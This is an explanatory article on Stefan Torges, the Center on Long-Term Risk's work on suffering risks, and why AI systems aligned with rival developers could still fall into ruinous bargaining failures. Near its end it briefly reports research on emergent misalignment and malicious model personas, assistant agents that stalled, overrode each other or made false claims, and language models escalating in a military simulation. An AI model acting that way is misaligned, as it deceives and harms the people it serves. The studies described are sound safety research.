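# Stefan Torges on reducing s-risks and preventing conflict between AI systems

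## Who is Stefan Torges, and how did the organisations he helped run come to focus on s-risks and AI conflict?

Stefan Torges is a nonprofit manager and grantmaker in AI safety. From 2018 to 2023 he held senior posts at the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity with offices in Berlin, and at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), the London research group that grew out of it. Both belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find where money and effort do the most good. Much of AI safety deals with systems that fail to do what their developers want. In his main piece on AI, "Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict" (2021), Torges asked whether developers could coordinate to prevent ruinous conflict between AI systems, which could happen even if the systems did what their developers wanted.

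An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond any that has existed so far. In 2019, a reader asked the Effective Altruism Foundation whether the s-risks it focused on mostly required artificial sentience to reach that scale, and it answered yes. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change civilisation profoundly. Torges used "alignment" to mean that an AI system tries to do, or actually does, what its developers want.

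### Torges's career

Torges graduated from Magdeburg in 2015 with a degree in philosophy, neuroscience and cognitive science. According to his profile on The Org, a third-party site that collects career histories, he then spent a year as a project manager at Sentience Politics, a group running political initiatives for animals, where he organised a conference and a campaign. From December 2016 to December 2018 he was executive director of Raising for Effective Giving (REG), which raises money for charities from professional poker players. EAF had incubated both Sentience Politics and REG.

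The sources disagree about the titles Torges held next. The Effective Altruism Foundation (2018) announced in its plans for 2019 that he had become co-executive director alongside Jonas Vollmer. The Org does not list that post and instead lists him as CLR's director of operations from November 2018 to June 2023, although CLR took that name only in 2020. His role seems to have changed in 2020. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's review of that year, the chief operating officer, Alfredo Parra, and a part-time analyst left, and Torges and Amrit Sidhu-Brar took over their responsibilities. Vollmer, who says he ran CLR, left in June 2020. Torges was also president of a sister charity in New York, the Effective Altruism Foundation, Inc.

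In 2020 he spent four months as a visiting fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. From May 2021 to June 2023, by The Org's dates, he was managing director and co-executive director of Polaris Ventures, a grantmaker now called Macroscopic Ventures. He oversaw more than $20 million in AI safety grants there, according to Forethought's *Stefan Torges* page. Macroscopic is also one of CLR's institutional donors, so a small group of people runs, funds and governs this work.

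He left the staff of both organisations in June 2023. He joined CLR's board on 3 July 2023, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK* page. (The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* (2021) page already lists him as a trustee, but it also covers the 2024 budget, so its date is clearly outdated.) In February 2024 he became head of fellowship at Non-Trivial. The Org still lists that as his current job, but Forethought lists it as a past one and gives his current title there as Head of Strategic Initiatives.

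### How EAF narrowed to s-risks

Lucius Caviola's *Effective altruism* describes the foundation he co-founded as a project incubator. In its early years, its projects had little to do with AI. REG had raised over $14 million from poker players by the time he wrote. Other projects covered global poverty, farm animals, the suffering of wild animals, and local effective altruism groups in German-speaking countries. Research on s-risks was done alongside them at the Foundational Research Institute (FRI). This research began small. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* (2026) page traces CLR's origin to July 2013, when volunteers did all the work, and puts spending for all of 2014 at $28,422.

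EAF then gave up projects one at a time. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Update on the future of Sentience Politics* announced that the animal campaigners would become independent and that their research would pass to a new Sentience Institute, to which EAF gave $60,000. EAF kept its wild animal research project until January 2019, when the project merged with another group to form the Wild Animal Initiative. During 2018 EAF began handing its local groups to others. A ballot initiative it had launched in Zurich succeeded, raising the city's development aid from $3 million to $8 million a year, but EAF did not plan another. It kept REG without expanding it. It also looked for someone to take over its service for tax-deductible donations, which had passed on about $2.5 million in 2018 but, by EAF's own estimate, had a net impact of only $57,851.

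Until 2018, EAF wrote, people worried about s-risks had collaborated little with the larger group worried about human extinction, even though both groups were interested in AI. Feedback from the larger group was part of the reason EAF began to do less public moral advocacy and more research, which it considered more pressing anyway. EAF admitted that at the end of 2018 it was still substantially uncertain about its strategic goals, and that it had not foreseen how much the turn to research would change its staff's daily work.

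In late 2019 EAF moved its headquarters from Berlin to London, where it expected to recruit and keep researchers more easily and to work with groups in London and Oxford. Some supporters objected, and EAF conceded that it had explained the decision carelessly. It also dropped both of its names, because staff found "Foundational Research Institute" too grandiose and outsiders confused EAF with the Centre for Effective Altruism. In early 2020 EAF and FRI combined their s-risk work as the Center on Long-Term Risk, which became an independent British charity at the end of 2021. The Swiss foundation was in formal liquidation by 16 December 2024, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation, and it ceased operations in 2025.

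### The case for putting s-risks, and AI conflict, first

Torges has rarely made this case in his own name. His forum posts, under the username stefan.torges, cover topics from hiring and research teams to Europe's role in AI governance, and those on s-risks are mostly announcements for CLR. He did point out in a discussion that, contrary to a common suspicion, most people in the movement with suffering-focused views do not endorse bringing about human extinction. The positive argument appears in the organisations' documents, most of which other people wrote. Vollmer wrote *Plans for 2020*, which set out EAF's strategy for that year. Torges gave feedback on the text and was the contact for readers who wanted to discuss the research.

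The argument starts from scale. If advanced technology can create minds that suffer, it can create them in numbers without precedent. A moral premise then raises the stakes. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *About us*, CLR holds that extreme suffering "cannot be easily outweighed by large amounts of happiness", so a splendid future for most would not simply cancel a terrible one for some. Yet EAF did not require its donors to accept that premise. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020* (2019), it was enough to care about the long-term future, to trust the organisation's priorities, and to agree with any one of these points:

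- some form of suffering-focused ethics deserves significant credence;
- s-risks are not unlikely compared with very positive futures;
- work on s-risks is particularly neglected and reasonably tractable.

Trusting the priorities meant, for example, accepting at least a 5–10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within twenty years. A year earlier, EAF had said that the neglect of s-risks, given how tractable it expected them to be, was a stronger reason to work on them than pessimism about the future. That seems like the right argument for outsiders, since it doesn't require unusual ethical views. But it relies mostly on tractability, for which EAF had the least evidence. In the same plans, EAF admitted that it had fallen short of its goals for written research. Outside endorsement was also provisional. The EA Forum's *S-risk* page notes that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours rates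 s-risks a "potential highest priority area", meaning they might rank at the top after closer study.

The reasons for singling out conflict between AI systems come from Jesse Clifton, whose research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in 2019. He was then a doctoral student in statistics and worked part-time for EAF. Torges posted a link to the agenda on the EA Forum in January 2020 but did not write it. EAF named Clifton as its primary author, and a colleague later called it solo-authored.

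In the preface, Clifton traced s-risks to malevolence, accident or conflict, and judged those from conflict to be "among the most important, tractable, and neglected". He worried most about strategic threats. A party that wants concessions from people who care about suffering has a reason to threaten to cause it, and some threats get carried out. He cited the Cold War as an example of how much danger threats have already caused, and expected transformative AI to raise the stakes. The agenda lists research questions, including whether one AI system will dominate or several will coexist, how such systems could make credible commitments, and which ways of bargaining avoid destruction. It also covers experiments with the learning systems of the day, the behaviour of human overseers, and the foundations of rational choice.

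EAF also gave a more practical reason in its reply to the reader who had asked about artificial sentience. Because future technologies are hard to picture in detail, it preferred measures that might help across many scenarios, such as research on peaceful bargaining and making the future less multipolar (less divided among several powerful systems). EAF described these measures only as "hopefully" more robust, and Clifton himself later came to doubt their robustness.

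### Strategy in 2020 and 2021

In December 2020, Torges posted CLR's plans for 2021 on behalf of the organisation. The plans put AI conflict first. CLR wanted to build a research field around bargaining between learning systems, using game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Malevolence came second, and it covered both cruel people in power and the possibility that an AI system might acquire a preference for creating suffering. CLR had taken up the subject only that year, after a post by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, and said it did not yet know how the area compared with its existing priorities.

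Research remained CLR's main activity, and it was still undecided about how far to publicise its results or advocate for its priorities. CLR planned to expand its grantmaking, but in-house research would come first, to show potential grantees what useful work looked like. More ambitious ideas included spinning off a machine learning laboratory and founding a university institute.

The budget rose from $994,000 for 7.4 full-time posts in 2020 to $1.83 million for an expected 13.7. Nearly all of that increase came from the larger team. Cost per post had jumped a year earlier, from about $77,000 in the 2019 budget to about $134,000, which EAF attributed to London's cost of living and the loss of free office space. Writing under the Center on Long-Term Risk's fundraiser for 2023, Torges warned that the organisation might have to downsize if it missed even its minimum goal, and the 2023 budget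 did shrink significantly.

As part of this strategy, EAF worked in 2019 with Nick Beckstead, then a program officer at the Open Philanthropy Project, a major funder in the movement, on two sets of guidelines for writing about astronomical stakes. In his, Beckstead advised the wider community to highlight beliefs and priorities that matter to people concerned with s-risks. In its own, EAF asked those people to write about pessimistic views of the future with more nuance, acknowledge moral uncertainty, and anticipate misreadings. EAF strongly wanted anyone persuaded by its writing to share its commitment against violence too.

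One reader of the plans thought the bargain was lopsided because authors on EAF's side had to present arguments against their own ethics, while authors on the other side only had to mention outcomes they already considered bad. EAF replied that both texts asked for much the same thing and that balanced arguments are more persuasive. The reader described the texts accurately, but he allowed that the deal might still be fair. EAF also expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and in the same sentence it pointed to a two-year, $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy. CLR later extended its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022.

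In the same review of 2020, CLR said a major theme of the year was the idea that AI developers might avert disastrous bargaining failures by coordinating on certain features of their systems. Clifton had published a technical analysis of the problem, and CLR promised a post on the governance challenges that would follow from it. Torges's article, which he shared on the forum on 9 March 2021, fits that description closely.

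### Clifton's doubt, and CLR's change of course

Clifton later led CLR as executive director. He stepped down in January 2025 because he had come to think over the previous year that "we are clueless about the sign" of interventions against s-risks, meaning that no one can tell whether they reduce or increase expected total suffering (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025).

Someone who is uncertain can still estimate that a measure helps more than it harms and act on that estimate, whereas someone who is clueless has no good grounds for saying whether the expected effect is positive or negative. CLR's own work gives reasons for this worry. It has kept much of its research unpublished because it thinks drawing attention to s-risks could be harmful, and it has studied cases in which promoting a peaceful method of bargaining might make AI systems less likely to use it. In 2021 some staff were already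 studying how to make decisions under deep uncertainty, after long discussion of how attempts to shape the far future might backfire.

The other researchers on CLR's conceptual team, Anthony DiGiovanni, Anni Leskelä and Nicolas Macé, had reached a similar view, but the remaining staff and the board, which included Torges, had not. Clifton thought it plausible that the doubt also applied to attempts to improve the long-term future in general. He shifted part of his time to animal welfare grantmaking at Polaris Ventures, though he wasn't confident that this avoided the problem.

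His successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, acknowledged that long-term consequences are hard to predict, that important considerations are probably still unknown, and that the low absolute likelihood of s-risks makes it harder to find measures that reliably help. They remained convinced that the mission should continue, but offered no argument that the expected effect is positive. A commenter suggested that the effects of one's actions are negligible beyond the first hundred years or so. That would make the problem more manageable, but it would also remove most of the reason for working on s-risks.

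The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) made this doubt a research topic. In CLR's *2025 Plans*, published that February, Taylor and Cook proposed work on "strategic readiness", the study of when and how an intervention reliably reduces s-risk. But they planned to put most of the effort into experiments on large language models. Outsiders could judge these experiments, which might also attract collaborators at AI companies. Taylor and Cook had not yet settled on a subject and were considering the characters that models adopt, how several models behave in long negotiations, and the use of AI for strategy research.

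They chose the characters, or "personas". Taylor left in August 2025, and Niels Warncke now leads the experiments. *A Case for Model Persona Research* (Warncke, Riché and Tan, 2025) describes the aim as understanding malicious personas and how they affect a model's behaviour outside its training. In the *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Cook reported that CLR had collaborated on the original paper on emergent misalignment, the finding that a model trained on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour can turn malicious much more widely. CLR also led work on inoculation prompting, a simple countermeasure that later work at Anthropic found effective against a related failure. Another project, still unpublished at the time, tested whether training models on games in which one side's gain is the other's loss makes them spiteful in other settings.

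This effectively reorders the 2021 priorities, because the Center on Long-Term Risk's experiments now centre on malice in AI systems, which was previously part of the second focus area. According to the center's *Model Persona Research Agenda*, its earlier experiments mostly measured traits that could lead to suffering through conflict. The new agenda covers how such traits arise and how to steer them, as well as motives for causing suffering that don't require conflict, such as sadism.

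The conceptual researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) still focus on conflict. They work on safe Pareto improvements, which CLR defines as changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever their original strategies. In 2025 CLR began drafting policies on these for AI companies, and it planned to turn the drafts into concrete requests in 2026. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) lists personas and safe Pareto improvements as the organisation's two research streams.

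## Why might AI systems that obey their developers still end up in ruinous conflict?

A bargaining failure is an outcome in which each party ends up much worse off than under an agreement they could have reached. War is the usual example, since fighting harms both sides and some settlement would normally have spared them that harm. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges applied the idea to multipolar scenarios, in which several powerful AI systems exist under different control. He wrote that if two such systems mishandled something like the Cold War, nuclear war might be the best case, because later technology could do far more damage.

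He called this an existential risk and wrote that the worst cases "could result in human extinction or even worse outcomes". He drew on Clifton's research agenda for the underlying problem, but he did not argue in the article for putting s-risks first. Someone who cares only about human survival, or about not wasting the resources of space, could accept the whole article.

### Why alignment does not rule it out

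Torges used "alignment" to describe the relationship between one AI system and its developers. Aligning each system with its developers doesn't resolve conflicts between developers who want different things. He compared this to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The American and Soviet governments were both arguably "aligned" with human values in a broad sense, since each would have considered total nuclear war a moral catastrophe. They still came close to such a war, even though both would probably have preferred complete surrender.

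The crisis ended peacefully, so the analogy shows that such a war is possible, not that it is likely. It also helps answer the objection that an obedient system would check with people before doing anything irreversible, since people were making the decisions themselves in 1962.

Torges thought alignment would be enough to prevent conflict only if the systems had identical goals and both knew it, which he considered unlikely in a multipolar scenario. Even then, alignment may not be enough. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trained one language model on the American convention of pulling right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. The two models had the same aim, but they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. They would presumably have succeeded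 if they could have agreed on a side beforehand, but agreement is harder to reach when each party also prefers a different convention.

### Why greater intelligence may not help

Torges argued that even superintelligent versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have been sure of avoiding the crisis. Bargaining skill helps in finding good agreements, but it doesn't determine which of them to choose or what to believe about an opponent at the start.

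Torges called the difficulty over agreements the mixed-motive coordination problem. Two parties must settle on the same Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning that neither can do better without the other doing worse, but they prefer different ones. His example was Bach or Stravinsky, a standard game in which two friends would rather attend a concert together than alone but have different favourite composers. The payoffs below are illustrative, not his own, with the Stravinsky fan's listed first.

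| | Bach fan goes to Stravinsky | Bach fan goes to Bach |
|---|---|---|
| **Stravinsky fan goes to Stravinsky** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky fan goes to Bach** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Meeting at Stravinsky gives the larger total (6 against 4), while meeting at Bach gives equal shares. Both are equilibria, because neither friend gains by going elsewhere alone. There is also a third equilibrium, in which both choose at random:

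- The Stravinsky fan picks Stravinsky with probability 2/3, which leaves the Bach fan indifferent between the concerts (2/3 × 1 = 1/3 × 2).
- The Bach fan picks Stravinsky with probability 2/7, which leaves the Stravinsky fan indifferent (2/7 × 5 = 5/7 × 2).
- They miss each other with probability 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 2/7 = 4/7.

On average the Stravinsky fan then gets 10/7 and the Bach fan 2/3. Giving in would have earned them more, 2 and 1 respectively.

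Negotiators who can talk to each other may still fail to agree if they have different standards for a good deal. One AI system might look for the largest total benefit and another for equal shares, without anyone having deliberately chosen these standards. Torges imagined one system making a take-it-or-leave-it offer to divide territory, with war to follow if the other refuses. The second system might refuse an offer that the first considers fair.

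Torges said that an AI system might reject an offer, even knowing that war will follow, because it has already committed to rejecting unfair offers. It might have made this commitment because a party that accepts anything invites bad offers. Training might favour such a commitment, or the system might copy it from people. The system or its overseers might also adopt one in a race to commit before the other side does. This works if the opponent yields, but is disastrous if the opponent has made a conflicting commitment.

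This is also why he rejected the idea that a cautious system should accept any Pareto-optimal deal. A Stravinsky fan who always gives in will get 2 every time and never 5. Torges expected developers to reject systems that were so easy to exploit, and pointed out that anything less accommodating leaves some chance of failure. That seems right, but a system could take a middle course, insisting on fairness when little is at stake and conceding more as fighting becomes more harmful. The argument only works if some systems fail to adjust in this way.

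Others might object that the game is too simple, since enemies can fight a limited war and then negotiate again. Torges replied that very destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments could make later bargaining impossible. He added that some realistic complications, such as uncertainty about the other side, make failure more likely.

### When a threat looks like a bluff

That uncertainty leads to what Torges called the prior selection problem. Parties often have private information, such as how willing they are to fight. The standard solution in game theory assumes that they know each other's priors, the beliefs they start with about this information. If their priors differ in ways they don't know about, one side may make a serious threat that the other takes for a bluff.

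Suppose, again for illustration, that a system would lose 10 units of value by giving in to a threat and 100 by being attacked. It should give in if it thinks the threat has more than a 10% chance of being real. The threatening system expects its opponent to put the chance at 20%, so it makes the threat and binds itself to carry it out. But the opponent starts with an estimate of 5% and refuses, so the attack goes ahead even though both systems acted sensibly given their beliefs.

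No rule of rationality determines which prior to adopt. In a machine learning system, the prior could depend on the random numbers that training started from, or on the opponents the system happened to meet in training. More evidence would not necessarily make different systems' beliefs converge, because several models of an opponent can fit the same behaviour. Torges conceded that mistakes of this kind need not be catastrophic. He claimed only that they seem much more likely to cause conflict than to prevent it.

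### What separate development adds

Systems that train together usually do worse when they fail to agree, so they tend to learn compatible habits. Systems from separate developers have not trained together, and Torges compared them to people from different cultures. His main evidence came from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Joseph Henrich and colleagues found that average offers among Western university students usually ranged from 42% to 48%, while averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%.

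Torges also cited a meta-analysis that found cultural differences in how people respond to offers, but not in the offers they make. The second finding is in some tension with Henrich's figures, which are about offers. But responses matter more for Torges's argument, because the war starts when one side rejects an offer.

Groups that play differently might still cooperate when they meet. On that question, Torges quoted a review in which most studies found less cooperation and more competition between cultures than within them. He considered this weak evidence because the studies did not seem to control carefully for distrust of strangers, which could produce the same result even without conflicting rules.

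Experiments with simple learning programs avoid this complication. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied parties that use different principles to choose among mutually beneficial outcomes. Clifton co-wrote the paper, and Torges had already cited the work as in progress at CLR, so it is not an independent check on his argument.

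In their version of Bach or Stravinsky, the players get payoffs of (4, 1) if they meet at one concert and (2, 2) if they meet at the other. Three impartial principles lead to different choices. Maximising the total payoff selects the first concert, and maximising the smaller payoff selects the second. Maximising the product of the average payoffs selects a fair coin toss between the concerts, which gives averages of 3 and 1.5 and a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert.

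Stastny and colleagues compared programs that had trained together with programs that had trained apart, using four games. In the two games with one obvious way to cooperate, even separately trained programs typically cooperated. The other two games had several ways to cooperate, which favoured different players. There, separately trained programs did slightly worse than those trained together when they followed the same principle, and much worse when they followed different ones. In one game, some programs treated a partner's attempt at fairness as cheating and punished it. Separate runs of one learning method, which had no explicit principle, settled on different outcomes, so using the same training method doesn't guarantee compatibility.

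The researchers also built programs that hold a set of principles and switch between them when a partner seems to follow a different one. In the repeated version of Bach or Stravinsky, two of these programs failed to coordinate only when their sets had no principle in common. But a program willing to accept either the largest total payoff or a more equal split gets the equal split whenever its partner insists on it. This is the trade-off Torges described between avoiding conflict and avoiding exploitation. The programs were simple and knew each other's payoffs exactly, so the results show how such failures can happen but not how often they would.

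### Could advanced systems reason their way to a shared rule?

Torges gave two reasons to doubt that developers can leave all this to more capable AI systems in the future. Development may already have fixed a system's priors or its preferences about bargaining. More fundamentally, agreeing on a rule for bargaining is itself a bargaining problem, because any rule favours someone. In the concert game, proposing to maximise the total amounts to proposing Stravinsky. A rule for choosing between rules has the same problem, as does any rule for choosing between those.

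He accepted that advanced systems might still discuss which principles are reasonable and settle on some acceptable to both. He replied only that training is not guaranteed to produce systems that reason like this. The regress supports no stronger conclusion, because people face it too whenever they negotiate about how to negotiate, and they often reach agreement anyway.

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) takes up the question in a series of posts on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. Clifton's post in the series, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, traces costly conflict between rational agents mainly to private information, an inability to commit to peace, and miscoordination. Advanced systems might handle the first two much better than people do. They could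 let rivals inspect copies of them, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to honour a treaty.

Inspection would also make the prior selection problem less serious, since starting beliefs matter less once each side can verify the facts. It would help less with the mixed-motive problem because, as Clifton pointed out, agents will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. Early systems might also be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect one another, or might fall behind their rivals if they took the time to make inspection possible. Partial progress could even be harmful, because a party whose commitments are more credible may make more threats.

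Clifton suggested a series of fallbacks, in which parties whose commitments clash move to a second bargaining procedure, then to a third if necessary. The regress would then give them more chances to avoid conflict. If each procedure failed half the time, independently of the others, all three would fail only one time in eight. However, a system that is stubborn in one procedure will probably be stubborn in the next, so the benefit could be much smaller.

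### Making disagreement less costly

Safe Pareto improvements, the subject of CLR's current conceptual work, aim to leave every party better off without settling who gets what. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) explains this with the game of Chicken. Two players each choose to dare or swerve, and both suffer badly if both dare. If each expects the other to swerve, neither will agree to toss a coin for the win. But they could still agree to write down their moves in secret and accept the payoffs in the right-hand column.

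| Moves | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' incentives stay the same, and someone who would have dared in the original game should still dare. If both dare, the agreement has them crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2 each. For the other results, the second player makes a normally irrational concession that gives the first player 8, and the first player then returns part of that payoff.

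The players don't have to agree on who would have won, which avoids the obstacle Torges described. But they must be able to make binding commitments together and must play the new game as they would have played the old one. Some unused gain must also be available to share. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, a 2024 paper, describes a related method called renegotiation, in which programs that would otherwise clash replace the bad result with one that is better for everyone. The parties could still disagree if several replacements are available, but they would have less to lose with the original settlement as a fallback.

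### Bargaining between today's language models

Hammond and at least forty co-authors, including Clifton, agreed with Torges that general advances in AI may not solve bargaining failures by default. They argued that failures under private information come from strategic incentives, not from a lack of ability. Experiments with language models partly test this claim, and many of the failures observed so far do look like a lack of ability.

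*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) describes an experiment in which copies of a single model represented three groups, and any of them could veto a plan. In one game, a failed vote would leave the groups with 41, 42 and 42 points. The second group's representative requested a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the first proposed one worth 77, 33 and 71, which the second vetoed. Only 6 of 60 games ended in a deal that benefited everyone, although such a deal was available in every game and a representative had asked for one. When the proposer could see how many groups each plan would benefit, the number rose to 31. Different standards of fairness are unlikely to explain the failures if a simple count helps that much.

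Other models have been too agreeable. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, which accepted deals that lost them money and failed to walk away when no good deal existed. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that models could work out what the other side wanted but did not reliably use this to get better results. The set-up can also make a large difference. In the simulations of *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026), models using their built-in reasoning reached agreement in none of 135 runs, compared with 141 of 180 runs with an added component called a ledger.

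*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) offers the closest parallel to Torges's claim about alignment. It compared one agent serving several users with teams in which each agent served a different user. The teams produced worse results for the group in every setting, even when the agents could communicate. Some agents stalled, overrode each other's actions or made false claims. But these agents were assistants handling things like calendars, and much less was at stake than with the systems Torges had in mind.

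The best evidence against frequent failure is *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, by Liang and Xu (2026). They ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and 98.9% ended in agreement. Some negotiations paired top models from different companies. The weakest models accepted loss-making contracts 19.2% of the time and the strongest never did, so this kind of failure seems to disappear as models improve.

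The models had something like the cultural differences Torges described. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share of the gains was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. When models from different companies met, who gained also depended on which company's model was buying and which was selling. The models took longer to agree than the theoretical benchmark, and under the experiment's assumptions about the cost of delay, the extra time used up 21–34% of the possible gains.

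Torges's argument is about systems that have committed themselves to conflicting demands and can do each other enormous harm. Liang and Xu's agents, by contrast, had no weapons, had made no binding commitments to reject unfair terms, and could keep making offers. Their results suggest that such agents rarely fail to agree in ordinary trade, even though their bargaining habits differ. Hammond and colleagues describe a less reassuring military simulation from 2024, in which all five language models tested showed some form of escalation even when peaceful options were available. Those models are now old, and they could have escalated through poor judgement as easily as through the incompatible standards that worried Torges.

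## Could AI developers prevent such conflict by coordinating?

Torges thought that today's AI developers are better placed to prevent bargaining failures than more far-sighted AI systems will be later, mainly because the developers know less. Any agreement on how AI systems should bargain will favour someone, but developers can hardly tell whom. They are unsure what they will want in the far future, which standard of fairness would suit them, and where a given agreement would lead. However, they can be much more confident that a ruinous conflict would be bad for them.

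### Why ignorance may help

In the concert game, for example, suppose two developers must choose a concert before learning which fan they will be, and each considers both roles equally likely. Stravinsky gives the Stravinsky fan a payoff of 5 and the Bach fan 1, so its expected value to each developer is (5 + 1)/2 = 3. The expected value of Bach is 2. Both therefore prefer Stravinsky and can agree on it in a short conversation. Game theorists call this a pure coordination game because the players only have to pick the same option and have no reason to argue over which.

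The developers can agree even if they have some idea which of them is the Stravinsky fan. If a developer has probability p of being the fan, Stravinsky is worth 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p, which is more than 2 whenever p is above 1/4. Two developers with chances of 70% and 30% would still agree, but at 80% and 20% they would not, because the second would expect only 1.8 from Stravinsky.

The calculation also assumes that developers are neutral about risk. A very cautious developer might prefer a guaranteed 2 to an even chance of 5 or 1. If both developers were equally ignorant and equally cautious, they would agree on Bach, so differing levels of caution would cause more trouble than shared caution.

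Timing matters more, because developers have to reach an agreement, and make it hard to undo, before they find out whom it favours. Liang and Xu found that models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain differently, which suggests that companies could already begin to find this out.

Torges gave two further reasons for optimism. First, most people fear losses more than they value equal gains, and they respond weakly to scale, so he expected developers to care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about winning a larger share of an enormous future. He expected AI systems to have less of this bias. Second, developers can't see the full range of possible deals. He relied on the political scientist Oran Young, who argued that negotiators who know the best available deals go straight to tactics for getting their favourite, while those who don't must explore the options together and are less likely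 to end in stalemate.

The resulting deal may be much worse than the best one available. Torges accepted this, though he noted that on some ethical views, wasting a large share of the universe's resources would be a tragedy not worth risking. He offered no evidence about AI developers specifically, and founders of AI companies may be more willing to take risks than most people.

### Compatible systems or a joint system

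Developers who want to solve the problem have two broad options. They can build compatible systems, which remain separate but share features that prevent harmful conflict between them, or build one system jointly.

For compatible systems, developers probably couldn't agree directly on starting beliefs or standards of fairness, because a machine learning system may contain these only implicitly, in its learned behaviour. They would have to agree on things they control, such as rewards and training environments. Torges gave four examples:

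- a formula for weighing the developers' interests, which all the systems would try to maximise, with rules for detecting and punishing departures from it;
- a procedure for high-stakes negotiations, in which the systems combine their descriptions of the situation and apply an agreed method to the result;
- common instructions for the people who approve or reject a system's behaviour while it learns to bargain;
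- written guidelines on bargaining, for systems that take instructions in ordinary language.

Torges compared the negotiation procedure to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The written guidelines look more practical now than in 2021, since developers already steer language models partly through written instructions.

Developers could build a joint system through anything from a shared engineering project to a full merger. If every developer took part, there would be no other AI system for it to bargain with. The developers would still have to agree on whose goals the system serves and how to divide ownership, so their interests would conflict under either option.

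Torges thought a joint system would be better for the world, especially in a close race. It would be harder to back out of and would end the race between the partners. But it would have to accommodate its owners' disagreements, and pooling their resources could speed up AI development in general. He did not try to weigh those side effects.

### What a lead or a close race changes

Torges used a toy model to see whether developers would coordinate by default. In it, two developers both understand the problem and can solve it. Coordinating takes almost no resources, and compatible systems prevent conflict as well as a joint system does. He argued that under these assumptions, the developers are playing the coordination game Bach or Stravinsky.

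If one developer moves first and the other can see the first's choice, they coordinate. A Bach fan whose friend is already at the Stravinsky concert gets a payoff of 1 by going there and 0 by staying away. This corresponds to a race with a clear leader, whose rival adapts to what the leader has built.

If the developers move at the same time, the model doesn't determine the result. This resembles a close race, in which each developer fixes its system's features before seeing the other's. A credible commitment could turn this into the sequential case, but only if one developer commits first and the other notices in time.

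Releasing a series of improved systems resembles playing the game repeatedly, and the result of repeated play is also uncertain. A Bach fan who refuses to attend Stravinsky for one round loses 1, but gains 1 in every later round if the friend gives in. Holding out can therefore be worthwhile whenever more than one later round remains. The friend would lose 3 per round by moving to Bach, and so has even more reason to resist. With early AI systems, failed coordination may do little harm, which makes holding out more tempting. Developers who get used to holding out would take a far greater risk by doing it with later systems.

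Torges concluded that coordination is close to guaranteed only when one developer is clearly ahead. This is only somewhat reassuring, because he thought such a leader might gain a decisive advantage anyway. Developers in the model also have a reason to race, because moving first raises the Stravinsky fan's payoff from 2 to 5 and the Bach fan's from 1 to 2.

Both players in this model know which concert they prefer, so the model restores the conflict of interest that the argument from ignorance had reduced. Torges wrote in a footnote that if uncertainty does turn the game into pure coordination, developers will succeed as long as they know about the problem, can communicate and can coordinate easily. He therefore modelled only the harder case. The prospects for coordination depend on how much developers will know about their own interests when they choose, and he did not estimate this.

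### Coordination without awareness

Developers who are unaware of the problem might still avoid it, though Torges considered this less likely. For example, if two laboratories release early systems that interact badly, each might adjust its own by trial and error until the systems interact well, without understanding the underlying cause. This compatibility might then carry over to their transformative systems. He thought this would depend heavily on how fast and how smoothly AI progresses.

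Systems could also be compatible because developers build them in similar ways. But Stastny and colleagues found that the same training method can produce incompatible systems. Or an outside company might sell a bargaining component so good that every developer adopts it.

Finally, developers might build a joint system for unrelated reasons, most likely to pool money or talent. Torges's examples were the wartime Quebec Agreement on nuclear weapons between Britain and the United States, the International Space Station, Concorde and the particle physics laboratory CERN. Companies might also want to share the risk of a ruinously expensive project, and governments might want to share the cost of research that others would copy anyway. But partners often pool resources to beat a rival, so two developers that merged could still be racing against a third.

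### Which solution developers would choose

Torges expected this to depend on how well each option would serve the developers once their systems were in use, and on how hard the deal would be to arrange. He approached the second question through new institutional economics, which studies how the costs of making and keeping agreements affect the form they take.

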